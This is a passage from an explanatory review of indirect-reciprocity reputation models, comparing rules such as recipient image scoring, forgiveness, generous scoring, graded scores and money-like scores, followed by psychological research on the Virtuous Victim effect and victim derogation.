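Two people then disagree e^(−τ) times as often as they would if their opinions were uncorrelated and the share of good opinions were the same. With b = 3c and 2% misjudgements, stern judging becomes stable when τ exceeds about 0.2, which is when gossip removes about 18% of these disagreements. But donors help only about 60% of the time at that point. For donors to help 90% of the time, gossip has to remove more than half of the disagreements.

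### Changing the recipient's image instead

Chris could also learn about Bob without talking to anyone. Suppose he thinks well of both Alice and Bob, then sees Alice refuse to help Bob. Under a donor-only norm, he concludes that Alice is bad. Okada and De Silva (2024), in *Towards feasible social norms in divided societies*, point out that he might reasonably suspect Bob instead.

In the model, an observer first checks whether an interaction fits their current opinions, given the norm. Each of the eight combinations of donor's image, recipient's image and action either fits or does not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to classify them. If the interaction does not fit, one of six updating rules then determines whose image the observer changes. Nearly all earlier studies used Rule 1, which always changes the donor's image. Rule 4 favors good images, so the observer changes a bad image to a good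 one where possible. If both players have the same image, the observer changes one of them at random.

Okada and De Silva illustrate the rules with image scoring, under which good donors are expected to help and bad donors to refuse. Suppose Chris thinks that Alice is good and Bob is bad, and he sees Alice refuse to help Bob. Her refusal conflicts with her good reputation, because a good donor should have helped. Under Rule 1, Alice becomes bad, which is the familiar weakness of image scoring. Under Rule 4, Bob becomes good because he is the only one of the two with a bad reputation, and Alice keeps hers. In the two-label model's notation, R1(G, B, D) = 1 and R2(G, B, D) = 1.

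This is forgiveness of a refused recipient, although Okada and De Silva reached it differently. The suspicion that Bob is bad has a smaller role. It arises under Rule 4 when Chris thought both players were good, and he is then equally likely to start to see Alice or Bob as bad.

To find out which combinations maintain cooperation, they simulated 100 players with b = 3 and c = 1. At the start, 98 followed the norm under test, one always helped and one always refused. Each player had a 10% chance of seeing each interaction, and errors in acting and observing each occurred 1% of the time. A generation lasted 1,000 interactions, and the last 100 counted towards payoffs. Players then tended to copy those who had earned more, and 1% switched strategy at random.

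The norms that did well tended to favour good images. Some resembled image scoring, and others resembled Fritz Heider's balance theory, the psychological idea that people try to keep their likes and dislikes consistent, for example by disliking whoever their friends dislike. In *Exploring cooperative norms to counter fragmented societies*, Okada (2024) recommends, based on the main finding, that favourable impressions take precedence. He also recommends tolerating people who help unconditionally, on the grounds that their presence makes cooperation more stable and more frequent.

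The simulations are a mild test of how well norms work when observers disagree. Every generation began with everyone thinking well of everyone else. In 1,000 interactions, an observer who sees one in ten will see any particular player act as donor only about once, so disagreements had little time to build up before opinions were reset. Each norm also competed with only two alternatives, always helping and always refusing, whereas Murase and Hilbe's stability test includes every other action rule.

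### Recipient image scoring

In *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, published in August 2026, Tham and colleagues searched more than a million norms and found 61 that were both highly cooperative and stable. All 61 revise recipients' reputations.

Recipient image scoring, the rule the team singled out, takes Chris's suspicion further than Okada and De Silva's Rule 4 does. Observers mark Bob as bad if they see Alice refuse him and as good if they see her help him, whatever they thought of him before.

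Alice's action shows what she thinks of Bob. Chris and Dan may have disagreed about him, but after watching her they both adopt her opinion. Tham's team does not expect the rule to have replaced gossip or public institutions, and suggests that these ways of reducing disagreement may have evolved together.

Murase and Hilbe say that their proof also covers norms that revise recipients, yet 61 such norms can be stable. This is possible because the proof requires independent opinions. If only one person in a large population watches Alice refuse Bob, that person adopts her opinion of Bob but hardly anybody else does, so opinions stay nearly independent and the proof applies. If many people watch, they all adopt her opinion at once, and the proof no longer applies. Recipient image scoring therefore needs many people to watch an interaction, or a community small enough for one person's change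 of opinion to matter.

### Agreement under stricter and more forgiving rules

A simple case shows how much agreement such rules can produce. Suppose everyone watches every interaction, attempts to help never fail, and each observer misjudges each player with the same small probability μ. Donors are judged by stern judging. At any moment, half the players were last seen as donors and half as recipients. Observers pass on their disagreements about a recipient to the donor, as before, but with recipient image scoring they disagree about the recipient only if one of them has just made a mistake. The chance of disagreement becomes

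d = ½[d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e] + ½e

which gives d = 2e/(1 + 2e). With 2% misjudgements, e is about 3.9%, and disagreement falls from 50% to about 7%.

But the second half of this equation is the same for any rule that ignores what observers previously thought of the recipient. The simplest forgiving rule, which makes every recipient good whatever the donor did, reduces disagreement exactly as much as recipient image scoring does. After Alice refuses to help Bob, though, everyone comes to think he is bad under recipient image scoring and good under the forgiving rule.

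To compare how isolated and shared bad opinions affect cooperation, let a be the probability that a randomly chosen opinion is bad and few others share it, and s the probability that it is bad and nearly everyone shares it. When errors are rare, the probability that a donor has an isolated bad opinion of the recipient she meets is a. If she does, she refuses to help, and nearly everyone condemns her for it.

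If the community revises only donors, s = a. With the forgiving rule, only the half of the players who were last seen as donors can have a shared bad reputation, so s = a/2. With recipient image scoring, recipients who are refused also get a shared bad reputation, and a recipient is refused with probability a + s. Then s = a/2 + (a + s)/2, which gives s = 2a.

Under simple standing, only mistakes produce isolated bad opinions, so their rate, a, equals the error rate, μ. Under stern judging, donors also earn them by helping people whom a few observers consider bad. If the community also judges recipients, a = μ + a/2, which gives a = 2μ. If it judges only donors, the equation becomes a = μ + a, which has no solution, and the rate of disagreement grows until it reaches one half.

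The community loses a share a + s of help. The reasoning about when Alice should refuse Bob then gives the stable range of b/c. A good reputation is worth b to Alice as a donor under recipient image scoring or if recipients' reputations never change, but only b/2 under the forgiving rule.

| Donor rule | Recipient's reputation | Help lost | Stable when b/c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple standing | never changes | 2μ | between 1 and 2 |
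| simple standing | always becomes good | 1.5μ | between 2 and 3 |
| simple standing | recipient image scoring | 3μ | between 1 and 3 |
| stern judging | never changes | half of all help | never |
| stern judging | always becomes good | 3μ | between 2 and 6 |
| stern judging | recipient image scoring | 6μ | above 1 |

The first and fourth rows reproduce the results of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki. The last row shows that recipient image scoring makes stern judging stable whenever b exceeds c, although stern judging is otherwise never stable when people judge for themselves. There is no upper limit, because when Alice thinks Bob is bad, two thirds of the observers agree with her and would condemn her for helping him.

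Forgiveness also makes stern judging stable, but only when b is between 2c and 6c. In return, the community loses half as much help. The trade-off between deterring cheats and repairing mistakes therefore remains, and the lower thresholds are still 1 and 2. Private opinions add an upper limit in every row with a stable range except the last.

These figures apply only when errors are rare and everyone is watching, and they test a norm only against players who act differently. They also leave out failed attempts to help, which do more damage under recipient image scoring. Tham's team searched many more norms and found that all 61 successful ones revise the recipient's reputation. This does not by itself favour recipient image scoring over forgiveness, since both do so.

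Recipient image scoring has no benefit under public assessment. By Murase and Hilbe's formulas, combining it with the leading eight leaves the threshold at 1 and raises the error sensitivity from 4 to 5. Observers who already agree about Bob learn nothing from how Alice treats him, and the rule adds another way for them to be wrong. It helps only by producing agreement among observers who would otherwise agree little.

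### The cost to the person refused

Observers can agree on an opinion that is wrong. If Alice has misread Bea and is the next donor Bea meets, Alice refuses to help her, and recipient image scoring spreads the mistake to everyone who sees the refusal. Under this rule, Bea loses nearly everyone's good opinion instead of just Alice's, and she keeps losing help until she gets a chance to help somebody.

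Nobody cheats in the simple case above, so every bad reputation in it is undeserved. Under recipient image scoring, two thirds of the bad opinions are shared by nearly everyone, compared with one third under the forgiving rule.

In the model, the exclusion and bullying that Tham warns about can happen without a mistake. If a donor refuses Carol out of spite, he damages her reputation as well as his own, and the next person who refuses her is following the norm.

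## Are there better ways for a bad reputation to recover?

Forgiving refused recipients raises the stability threshold from 1 to 2 and lowers the error sensitivity only from 3 to 5/2, if we count for each community only the kinds of error it can make.

A community can also be lenient without revising the recipient's reputation. It might excuse donors, forgive at random, score reputations on a finer scale, judge people on more than one action, or replace reputations with something like money. Several of these protect Bea, whom an observer misread, better than forgiving her after a donor refuses to help her. They differ mainly in what cheating they allow.

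### Forgiving bad donors without an apology

Murase and Hilbe use the name "secondary sixteen" for the 16 stable norms that forgive bad donors without an apology. The simplest of them, Forgiver, assigns a bad reputation only when a good donor refuses to help a good recipient. A bad reputation therefore lasts until the player's next turn as donor, whether or not they help on that turn.

Under Forgiver, Ed, who never helps anyone, alternates between a bad and a good reputation. His reputation becomes bad when he refuses someone and good again when he refuses on his next turn as donor. His reputation is good half the time, so he earns an average of b/2 over one turn as donor and one as recipient, while a player who follows the norm earns b − c. Ed does worse only if b exceeds 2c. He earns the same b/2 in a community that judges both players after every interaction and forgives refused recipients.

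Mistakes do far more damage under Forgiver, though. If an observer mistakenly judges Bea to be bad, good donors refuse her, and she also refuses others, because she regains a good reputation without helping. Her bad reputation causes two refusals on average, compared with half a refusal if the community forgives refused recipients.

In Murase and Hilbe's formula, a failed attempt to help then leads to three refusals, and misjudging a donor or a recipient leads to two each, so the error sensitivity is 7. Forgiver cannot make errors about recipients, and without them the sensitivity is 5. The leading eight do better on both measures, with an error sensitivity of 4, or 3 without errors about recipients, and a threshold of 1 instead of Forgiver's 2.

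Combining the two kinds of forgiveness doesn't improve on the leading eight. If a community follows one of the secondary sixteen and also forgives refused recipients, one bad reputation causes one refusal, the same as under the leading eight without such forgiveness. But b then has to exceed 3c, and observers need more information than under simple standing, because all of the secondary sixteen treat good and bad donors differently.

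One advantage of Forgiver, which the error sensitivity does not measure, is that someone with nothing to give can recover a good reputation. Under the leading eight, that person can never apologise and so stays bad. Under Forgiver they recover at their next turn as donor, and under a forgiving recipient rule they recover as soon as someone refuses them.

### Generous scoring

Image scoring fails because every refusal, however justified, gives the donor a bad reputation. Generous scoring also gives donors a good reputation for helping, but it forgives a refusal with probability 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, two refusals in three, on average, leave the donor with a good reputation.

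The probability balances what Alice loses by refusing against what she saves. A good reputation is worth b, and refusing lowers her chance of having one by c/b, so she loses c on average. She also saves c by not helping, so she earns the same either way, whoever the recipient is. Glynatsi and colleagues call a norm with this property an equalizer, because it gives every rare player the same payoff as everyone else.

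For example, if b = 3 and c = 1, Ed is good two thirds of the time and earns 2 over one turn in each role. A player who follows the norm also earns 2, because he receives 3 and gives up 1.

Generous scoring handles mistakes fairly well. Under image scoring, one bad reputation leads to an endless chain of refusals. Here each refusal passes the bad reputation on with probability c/b, so the expected number of refusals is

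1 + c/b + (c/b)² + … = b/(b − c)

Putting this into Murase and Hilbe's formula, with no errors about recipients, gives an error sensitivity of 2b/(b − c), which is 4 when b = 2c, 3 when b = 3c and 2.5 when b = 5c. Generous scoring therefore matches the leading eight at b = 3c and the forgiving recipient rule at b = 5c.

It also works when opinions are private. Observers judge Alice only by what she did, so disagreeing about Bob cannot make them disagree about whether she was right to refuse him. If observers misjudge 2% of donors and b = 3c, donors help 97% of the time, whether opinions are shared or independent. Under simple standing with one observer per interaction, they help only 87.5% of the time.

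However, generous scoring is only neutrally stable. Ed earns the same as everyone else, so selection does not remove him. Players who help everybody can drift in too. Neither kind of player pays attention to reputations, so a good reputation becomes less valuable as they become more common. If they make up a tenth of the population, helping improves Alice's prospects by only 0.9c, which is less than the c she gives up by helping. Selection then favours the players who help least.

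An equalizer need not produce much cooperation, either. Glynatsi and colleagues describe another one, cautious scoring, which is stricter about bad recipients. Refusing a bad recipient always makes the donor bad, and helping one makes the donor good only with a small probability. A donor then comes out good only by meeting a good recipient or through an observer's mistake. If h is the share of good players and μ is the rate of misjudgements, then

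h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ

The solution is h = 1/2 for any μ above zero, so half of all requests for help fail even if misjudgements are very rare.

### Random generosity in the leading eight

Since a little randomness rescues image scoring, it might also rescue the leading eight when observers disagree. Schmid and colleagues tested two ways of adding it. With assessment generosity, an observer who would normally judge someone bad occasionally judges them good. With action generosity, a donor who would normally refuse occasionally helps.

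They first mixed 30 players who always helped, 30 who always refused and 30 who followed standing. Standing differs from simple standing only in how it treats bad donors who meet bad recipients. Observers misread 5% of the actions they saw. The table shows the opinions of the players who followed standing when each kind of generosity was used 5% of the time.

| | Bad opinions of each other | Good opinions of defectors |
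|---|---|---|
| no generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| assessment generosity | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| action generosity | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Judging people more kindly made the followers of standing think worse of each other. Suppose Chris generously decides that Ed is good, but Dan does not and refuses to help Ed. Chris then judges Dan to be bad for refusing someone Chris considers good. Even when nobody misread anything, assessment generosity alone led the followers to hold bad opinions of each other 4.1% of the time.

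Action generosity avoids this because it is visible. If Dan helps Ed out of kindness, everyone watching sees the help, and no one has privately changed their opinion of Ed. The drawback is that defectors get more help.

Schmid and colleagues then let 50 players copy whoever earned more, with b = 5c and each player seeing 90% of interactions. Without generosity, players used the strategy of always refusing to help 65.8% of the time. This rose to 67.0% with action generosity and 78.6% with assessment generosity. Both kinds of generosity made it harder for players who help everyone to displace those who use standing, but also harder for those who use standing to displace defectors.

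Of the leading eight norms, only staying benefited from generosity. Its share rose from 24.3% to 27.4% with action generosity, and it did best when donors helped about 8% of the people they would normally refuse. Consistent standing was the only norm that players followed more than half the time, and it did best without generosity. Apart from standing, consistent standing and staying, none of the eight sustained cooperation, with or without generosity.

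Generosity works for generous scoring but not for the leading eight. Schmid and colleagues argue that this is because a generous leading-eight donor pays c and may also lose her good reputation, since she helped someone whom others consider bad. Donors can lose their reputation this way under strict norms such as stern judging. But standing never condemns a donor for helping, and generosity did not improve it either, so there the help that goes to defectors must explain the result.

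These simulations don't necessarily count against forgiving refused recipients, although that also means judging bad people kindly. Under assessment generosity, each observer forgives at a different moment. Under a forgiving recipient rule, everyone who sees Alice refuse Bob forgives him at the same time, and this coordination reduces disagreement if many people are watching. A community that forgave refused recipients only some of the time would lose this advantage if each observer decided at random whether to forgive.

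### Graded reputations

Another approach is to make a reputation harder to lose. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the two labels with a score from −R to R that each observer keeps for every other player. An observer adds one point for an action judged good under the norm and subtracts one for an action judged bad. Anyone with a score of 0 or more counts as good, and the observer then applies one of the leading eight as usual.

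Suppose R = 5 and Bea has the top score of 5 with everyone. If Chris misreads her, she drops to 4 with him and remains good, so he still helps her and the mistake has no further consequences. Likewise, a defector with a score of −5 stays bad even if an observer mistakes one of his refusals for help.

Suppose Bea always acts correctly, and an observer misreads each of her actions with probability 10%. With two labels, the observer thinks she is bad 10% of the time. With scores from −5 to 5, the observer has to misread her at least six more times than they read her correctly, starting from the top score, before she counts as bad. In the long run, they think she is bad only about one time in 530,000. Even with just three scores, −1, 0 and 1, they think she is bad only about 1% of the time.

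Real populations do less well because observers also disagree about recipients and some players are defectors. In the simulations, four of the leading eight norms kept cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of actions. With only two labels, such noise had undermined most of the eight. Followers of all eight norms became better at telling defectors from everyone else, including followers of the strict norm called judging, who had ended up condemning everybody.

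The scores also help people to agree again after a single disagreement. A population with R = 3 was more likely to recover than one with two labels, and did so in fewer steps. Its recovery time grew in proportion to the number of players, N, whereas with two labels it can grow as fast as N log N.

But the same cushion protects a cheat who keeps track of her own score. Alice can start at 5, refuse five good recipients in a row and still be good, with a score of 0. After that she can alternate between helping, which raises her score to 1, and refusing, which returns it to 0. She always receives help but gives it only half as often as everyone else, so she gains c/2 per turn as donor on average, however large b is. If observers sometimes misread her, she only needs to keep a few points in reserve.

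The simulations did not include such a player. They tested graded scores against people who always help and people who always refuse, and the scores identify both very well. Subtracting two points for a refusal would let Alice refuse only one request in three without damaging her reputation, but it would also make each misreading of Bea twice as serious.

### Looking twice

Observers could also wait to judge someone until they have seen more than one action. Sebastián Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule called "look twice, forgive once", in which an observer looks at two of someone's actions and considers that person good if at least one was good. According to Penn Today, the motivation is that most models assume people judge on limited information, although social media now provides plenty. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that private observers can reach agreement this way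 without gossip or a central authority, provided they tolerate some bad actions.

The model of independent opinions shows why the second look helps so much. Under simple standing, an action looks bad to an observer if the observer misjudges it, or if the donor refused someone the observer thinks is good. If u is the share of bad opinions and μ the rate of misjudgements, the probability of this is

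m = μ + (1 − 2μ)u(1 − u)

With one look, u = m, which gives a cooperation rate of 87.5% when μ is 2%. With two looks and one bad action forgiven, both actions have to look bad, so u = m². This makes u about 0.04%, so donors help about 99.96% of the time. Stern judging does almost exactly as well with two looks, although its followers help only half the time with one.

Forgiving is essential. If observers look twice and condemn anyone with at least one bad action, u is 1 − (1 − m)². Under simple standing, donors then help only about 55% of the time, much less than if observers had looked once, because strict observers who see more actions have more chances to find fault.

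The rule is also good at catching Ed. If 2% of judgements are wrong, the chance that at least one of his two refusals looks good is about 4%. It is much less effective against someone who cheats occasionally. Suppose Alice refuses a random share x of good recipients and nobody makes mistakes. Both of the actions an observer looks at are refusals with probability x², so she loses bx² and saves cx. Her net gain is

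x(c − bx)

This is positive whenever x is less than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, Alice does best by refusing one good recipient in six, which earns her 2.08 instead of 2. If observers always looked at her two most recent actions, she could refuse every second person and never look bad.

Mistakes reduce this temptation, because a deliberate refusal is riskier when an observer might also misread the other action. But with 2% misjudgements, an occasional refusal remains advantageous until b exceeds about 26c. Looking twice and keeping graded scores therefore have the same weakness. Both separate mistakes from habits, and a careful cheat can make her refusals look like mistakes. A community that forgives refused recipients penalises every refusal, though only half as heavily as the leading eight do.

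### Scores that work like money

All of these methods rely on observers. Frean and Marsland (2023), in *Score-mediated mutual consent and indirect reciprocity*, asked whether the donor and the recipient could manage the scores themselves, without supervision. Each player has a score that changes only if both players agree. Frean and Marsland searched a very large set of possible agreements for those that could spread when rare and resist others once common.

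In all the successful agreements, helping raises the donor's score and lowers the recipient's. Carol can therefore get help only if she has points to lose, and Alice has a reason to help because she can use the point she earns to get help later. With two labels, this kind of rule cannot sustain cooperation, because a good person who accepts help becomes bad. It works with numerical scores because Carol can go from nine points to eight and still get help next time.

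Reputation has long been compared to money. *The Devil's Dung?* quotes Martin Nowak's remark that reputation is the money that fuels indirect reciprocity, but also points out that other people decide Carol's reputation, whereas she agrees to each payment. Her agreement answers the objection, raised by Marietta Leina and colleagues, that a person's standing should change only through their own choices.

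Money also deals with mistakes simply. If Alice means to help Carol and fails, Carol keeps her point. Carol goes without help once, but neither of them loses anything else. There are no observers to misjudge anyone. Ed can spend any points he starts with, but then nobody helps him until he helps someone.

The most successful agreement differs from ordinary money in that when two players with no points meet, the donor helps and receives a newly created point, while the recipient stays at zero. Frean and Marsland found that this agreement is evolutionarily stable and gives higher payoffs than its rivals. But it needs a way of creating points that players cannot abuse, which physical tokens do not provide. When Frean and Marsland required the total score to stay the same, agreements closer to ordinary money did best.

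A fixed total has a cost even if nobody cheats or makes mistakes. Points move between randomly chosen people, so some players run out through bad luck. Frean and Marsland found that scores settle into a geometric distribution, in which zero is the most common score. If players have m points on average, the share with none is

1/(1 + m)

If players pay for help with points, half of them cannot pay when the average is one point each, and one in ten cannot when the average is nine. The leading eight norms lose about three acts of help per thousand when errors in acting and in judging donors each occur once per thousand. A community using points would need an average of about 330 per player to do as well.

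People with no points are in much the same position as Bea. They have done nothing wrong, donors refuse them, and they can recover only by helping someone. If the average is nine points, this takes a little over two rounds, because they have to be the donor and meet someone who has points to give.

Adding points doesn't completely solve the problem. An extra point is useful to Alice only if she would otherwise have run out. Running out takes eight rounds on average if the average is one point and she has one, and 200 if the average is nine and she has nine. The more points there are, the longer she has to wait for a return on helping, and a player who might leave before then has little reason to help. This fits the simulations in the published version of *The Devil's Dung?*, where money exchange is evolutionarily stable and can displace reputation systems, but too much money in circulation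 makes defection more profitable.

### Excusing donors when errors are common

Under public assessment, the closest alternative to forgiving refused recipients is still to excuse some donors. When errors are rare, excusing half of all unjustified refusals gives the same threshold and error sensitivity as forgiving every refused recipient. Researchers can use Glynatsi and colleagues' method to check whether this holds when errors are common, and how lenient a community can be.

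Their condition for stability compares the reputation that a donor gains by helping with what it costs. Under simple standing or stern judging, a good reputation is worth b. If the community excuses a share g of unjustified refusals and misjudges donors with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation by (1 − g)(1 − 2μ). Cooperation is stable if b times this amount exceeds c, which gives

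g < 1 − c / [(1 − 2μ)b]

The right-hand side is also the exact probability with which generous scoring must forgive to keep all payoffs equal when donors can be misjudged. Simple standing is strictly stable for any smaller g, because it already gives donors a reason to refuse bad recipients.

If attempts to help fail with probability μe and observers mistakenly see a refusal as help with probability ε, the term (1 − 2μ) becomes (1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)(1 − ε). The table shows the largest share of unjustified refusals a community can excuse.

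| b/c | No errors | 10% of donors misjudged | 10% of each of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 17% | none |
| 2 | 50% | 38% | 23% |
| 3 | 67% | 58% | 49% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 69% |

Errors therefore reduce how lenient a community can be, even though leniency is most useful when errors occur. The effect is severe when b is only slightly larger than c and modest when b is several times c.

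Staying allows slightly more forgiveness, because a bad reputation lasts longer under it and so harms the player more. At b = 1.5c, with 10% of donors misjudged, a community that follows staying can excuse up to 24% of unjustified refusals instead of 17%. The longer punishments leave slightly fewer players with a good reputation, 89% compared with 90%.

Excusing some unjustified refusals can be exactly equivalent to forgiving recipients. If every kind of error except mistaking refusals for help occurs 10% of the time, excusing half of unjustified refusals gives the same cooperation rate (77.9%) and the same threshold (about 2.8) as forgiving every refused recipient.

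Excusing donors is easier to adjust, though. If errors are rare, a community with b = 1.5c can lower its error sensitivity from 3 to 2.75 by excusing a quarter of unjustified refusals. Forgiving refused recipients gives no improvement at that ratio if the community misjudges recipients as often as donors.

The choice between them also depends on which mistakes are more common. At the same threshold of 2, forgiving recipients does better if the community misjudges donors more often than recipients, and worse if the reverse is true.

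The numbers in the table below come from different settings, so they are not directly comparable. The error sensitivities apply to populations in which everyone follows the norm and errors are rare, and they exclude errors that a community cannot make. The simulations of random generosity and graded scores also include players who always help or always refuse, so a lower cooperation rate there does not necessarily mean a worse rule.

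| Way of recovering | Assessment | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgiving refused recipients | public | threshold 2, error sensitivity 5/2 | halves the penalty for cheating |
| Forgiver | public | threshold 2, error sensitivity 5 | two refusals for each bad reputation |
| excusing half of unjustified refusals | public | threshold 2, error sensitivity 5/2 | no benefit to people whom observers misread |
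| generous scoring | public or private | error sensitivity 3 if b = 3c | selection does not remove cheats |
| random generosity, with standing | private | defection rises from 65.8% to 67.0% (actions) or 78.6% (assessments) | more help for defectors, or more disagreement |
| graded scores | private | four norms keep cooperation well above 75% with 10% misreadings | a careful cheat can refuse every second person |
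| look twice, forgive once | private | donors help 99.96% of the time with 2% misjudgements | occasional refusals pay |
| money-like scores, fixed total | no observers | donors help 90% of the time with nine points per player | no help for people who run out |

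## Do people judge others by how they have been treated?

Models can show what would happen if a community revised recipients' reputations, but not whether people do this. Psychologists have found evidence of both sympathy for victims and suspicion of them, though mostly after events more serious than a refusal to help.

### The Virtuous Victim effect

*Virtuous victims* (Jordan and Kouchaki, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 9,676 participants, nearly all of them online. In the basic design, participants read one of two versions of a story. In the first, a student called Sarah has classmates over to study, and one of them, Gabrielle, looks something up on Sarah's iPad. In the second, Gabrielle also breaks in later and steals the iPad. Sarah behaves the same way in both. Participants then rated how moral and how trustworthy she is, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("extremely").

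Across six stories of this kind, participants rated victims 0.50 points more moral (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.60) and 0.49 points more trustworthy than non-victims. Jordan and Kouchaki call this the Virtuous Victim effect. The effect is about a third of a standard deviation, so the ratings of victims and non-victims overlap considerably. The table shows the difference for each story.

| Wrong done to the target | Morality (95% interval) | Trustworthiness |
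|---|---|---|
| a classmate steals an iPad | 0.52 (0.39 to 0.65) | 0.50 |
| a manager takes credit for an idea | 0.39 (0.13 to 0.66) | 0.48 |
| a doctor recommends a harmful drug for profit | 0.30 (0.02 to 0.59) | 0.20 (not significant) |
| a classmate verbally attacks the target for owning a gun | 0.52 (0.26 to 0.79) | 0.47 |
| a man continues sexual advances after the target asks him to stop | 0.19 (−0.13 to 0.51; not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
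| an acquaintance rapes the target | 0.99 (0.71 to 1.27) | 1.10 |

The story about sexual advances was the only one with no significant effect on morality. It did not make clear what the man did next, and Jordan and Kouchaki suggest that participants may have been less sure that others would see the incident as a wrong. The interval for this story is wide enough to include an effect of the usual size, so there may still be an effect.

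The effect was less reliable when victims told their own stories. It appeared when they described the theft of an idea, but not when they described the theft of the iPad, which happened while they were out. Listeners may have had more doubts about a theft that the victim did not see.

### Why victims might seem more moral

Jordan and Kouchaki propose the Justice Restoration Hypothesis, which is that people see victims as good because this strengthens their motivation to help victims and punish wrongdoers. People often benefit from doing both, for example because others admire them for it.

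In one experiment, when the story described the victim of an idea theft as generous and considerate, participants' willingness to help her rose by 3.0 points on a nine-point scale. Their willingness to punish the thief rose by only 0.6 points.

Another experiment varied what participants stood to gain. They imagined working at an advertising agency where staff developed ideas in teams. Some imagined that they had publicly criticised this system because it led to theft, and others that they had publicly defended it. The critics rated the victim of a theft 0.58 points more moral than a non-victim. Among the defenders, for whom drawing attention to a theft would be embarrassing, the difference was not significant (−0.17).

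Jordan and Kouchaki checked whether the defenders had simply taken the theft less seriously. They asked a separate group to take one of the two perspectives, and both halves clearly saw the target as a victim (8.3 and 8.0 out of 9). But this group thought a defender would still gain slightly from helping the victim, and would neither gain nor lose by punishing the thief. So the experiment seems to have weakened the incentives rather than reversed them.

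Jordan and Kouchaki also tested three other explanations. The first was that Sarah might look good only in contrast to Gabrielle, but participants rated Sarah 0.43 points lower when Gabrielle robbed someone else. The second was that people might think well of anyone who suffers a loss, but Sarah's moral ratings hardly changed (0.05) when an earthquake or a stray cat destroyed the iPad. The third was that people might believe victims tend to behave well, but participants did not expect victims to do more good deeds or fewer bad ones, or to return more money in an economic game.

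The last result is a problem for the view that a reputation predicts behaviour. It is less of a problem for the models, where donors only use reputations to decide whom to help.

### What this implies for the recipient rule

The targets in these stories were ordinary people, who would count as good in a model with two labels. The effect therefore supports setting R2(G, G, D) and R2(B, G, D) to 1, so that a good recipient stays good when someone wrongs them. The first setting reduces the damage from failed attempts to help without making cheating more attractive. In a model with a neutral label, the effect could also raise a neutral victim to good.

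The evidence does not support forgiving a bad recipient after a justified refusal (R2(G, B, D) = 1). When Alice rightly refuses to help Bob, who has a bad record, nobody has wronged him. The results for accidents suggest that people do not see someone as more moral just because he has suffered a loss. Under the Justice Restoration Hypothesis, observers also have no reason to think better of Bob, because they have no cause to punish Alice or compensate him.

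Even for good recipients, the stories don't fully match the models. Gabrielle takes something from Sarah, whereas a recipient who gets no help in the donation game is no worse off than before. The models also assume that an observer's judgment doesn't depend on the observer's own interests. If it does, as the advertising experiment suggests, two people who see the same event and know the same facts could disagree about the victim.

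### Victims with a bad record

Jordan and Kouchaki gave some targets minor faults. The patient in the story about the doctor could be "a bit self-focused" but usually helped when a friend needed a favour. The effect was smaller in this story than in the other four where it was significant, though the type of wrong, rather than the patient's character, could explain the difference.

Bešić (2024) ran a stronger test in *Efekat moralne žrtve* ("The Virtuous Victim effect"), a University of Sarajevo thesis. The first experiment, with 350 participants, replicated the effect. In the third, 113 participants read about a student called Armin. In one version, a classmate steals his tablet. In the other two, Armin deals cocaine, and in one of these a customer breaks in and steals a packet.

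Participants rated the ordinary victim's morality at 7.22 out of 9 on average. They rated the dealer's at 3.02 when nobody robbed him and 2.50 when the customer did, a difference that was not significant. The 95% interval for this difference, calculated from the means and standard deviations, runs from about −1.4 to 0.3. A gain of half a point, like the one Jordan and Kouchaki found, is therefore unlikely, but a small gain is possible. Participants also blamed the dealer more than the ordinary victim for the theft (10.7 versus 5.2 on a scale from 3 to 21).

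Being robbed did not restore the dealer's reputation. But this does not test forgiveness after a justified refusal, because the customer is a thief who buys cocaine. The closest entry is R2(B, B, D), which rarely matters in a cooperative community. Armin also lost cocaine rather than a tablet, and participants may not have considered that much of a loss.

Bešić's second experiment, with 223 students, found that victims' moral credit can disappear. When justice was later restored in the story without the victim's involvement, participants rated the victim no more moral than a non-victim. They rated victims who retaliated in kind as less moral than non-victims. Bešić takes the first result as support for the Justice Restoration Hypothesis, since people would have no further reason to praise a victim once the wrong had been put right.

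### Thinking worse of victims

An older line of research studies victim derogation, in which people think worse of someone because that person suffers. In the first such experiment, by Lerner and Simmons in the 1960s, participants watched what they believed was live video of a woman receiving painful electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. Those who expected the shocks to continue rated her character less favourably than those who thought they had ended. The usual explanation is that people want to believe the world is just, and can keep believing this by deciding that the victim is a bad person.

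Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2020), in *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, combined 55 studies of victim derogation, with 5,947 participants. On average, people rated victims 0.15 standard deviations worse when the injustice was greater, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.27. The true average may be smaller, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. Under one assumption about moderate publication bias, the estimate falls to 0.04.

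The size of the effect also varied widely between studies. Derogation was stronger when participants encountered the suffering in a more upsetting way. Dawtry and colleagues' fitted line predicts a drop of about 0.5 standard deviations for suffering on a live camera, but only 0.04 for a written account by a third person. The live-camera studies also tended to be older, so a change in attitudes could have produced the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, Dawtry and colleagues ran two new experiments, one of which compared video of a robbery with a written description. In both, the more upsetting presentation led to more derogation.

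This partly reconciles derogation with the Virtuous Victim effect, which Jordan and Kouchaki measured using written stories. Another difference is that Jordan and Kouchaki compared victims of wrongdoing with non-victims, while many derogation studies compared victims who suffered more with those who suffered less. Some of those studies were about illness or accidents rather than wrongdoing.

Blaming victims for what happened is also different from judging them immoral. Jordan and Kouchaki point out that someone can think a victim careless and still consider her a good person. In Bešić's third experiment, participants who blamed the victim more also rated him less moral (a correlation of −0.57), but that figure combines ratings of the dealer and the ordinary student, so it partly reflects the difference between the two.

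Rawlings, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Are Victims Virtuous or Vilified?*, argue that derogation of victims is weakening and may even be turning into admiration. That would give people a reason to present themselves as victims. Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) describe "victim framing", in which someone casts an alleged perpetrator as the real victim to win support and reduce blame. In the donation game, a recipient cannot pretend that a donor refused, but a real community that gave victims credit would have to check their claims.

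### How people update a donor's reputation

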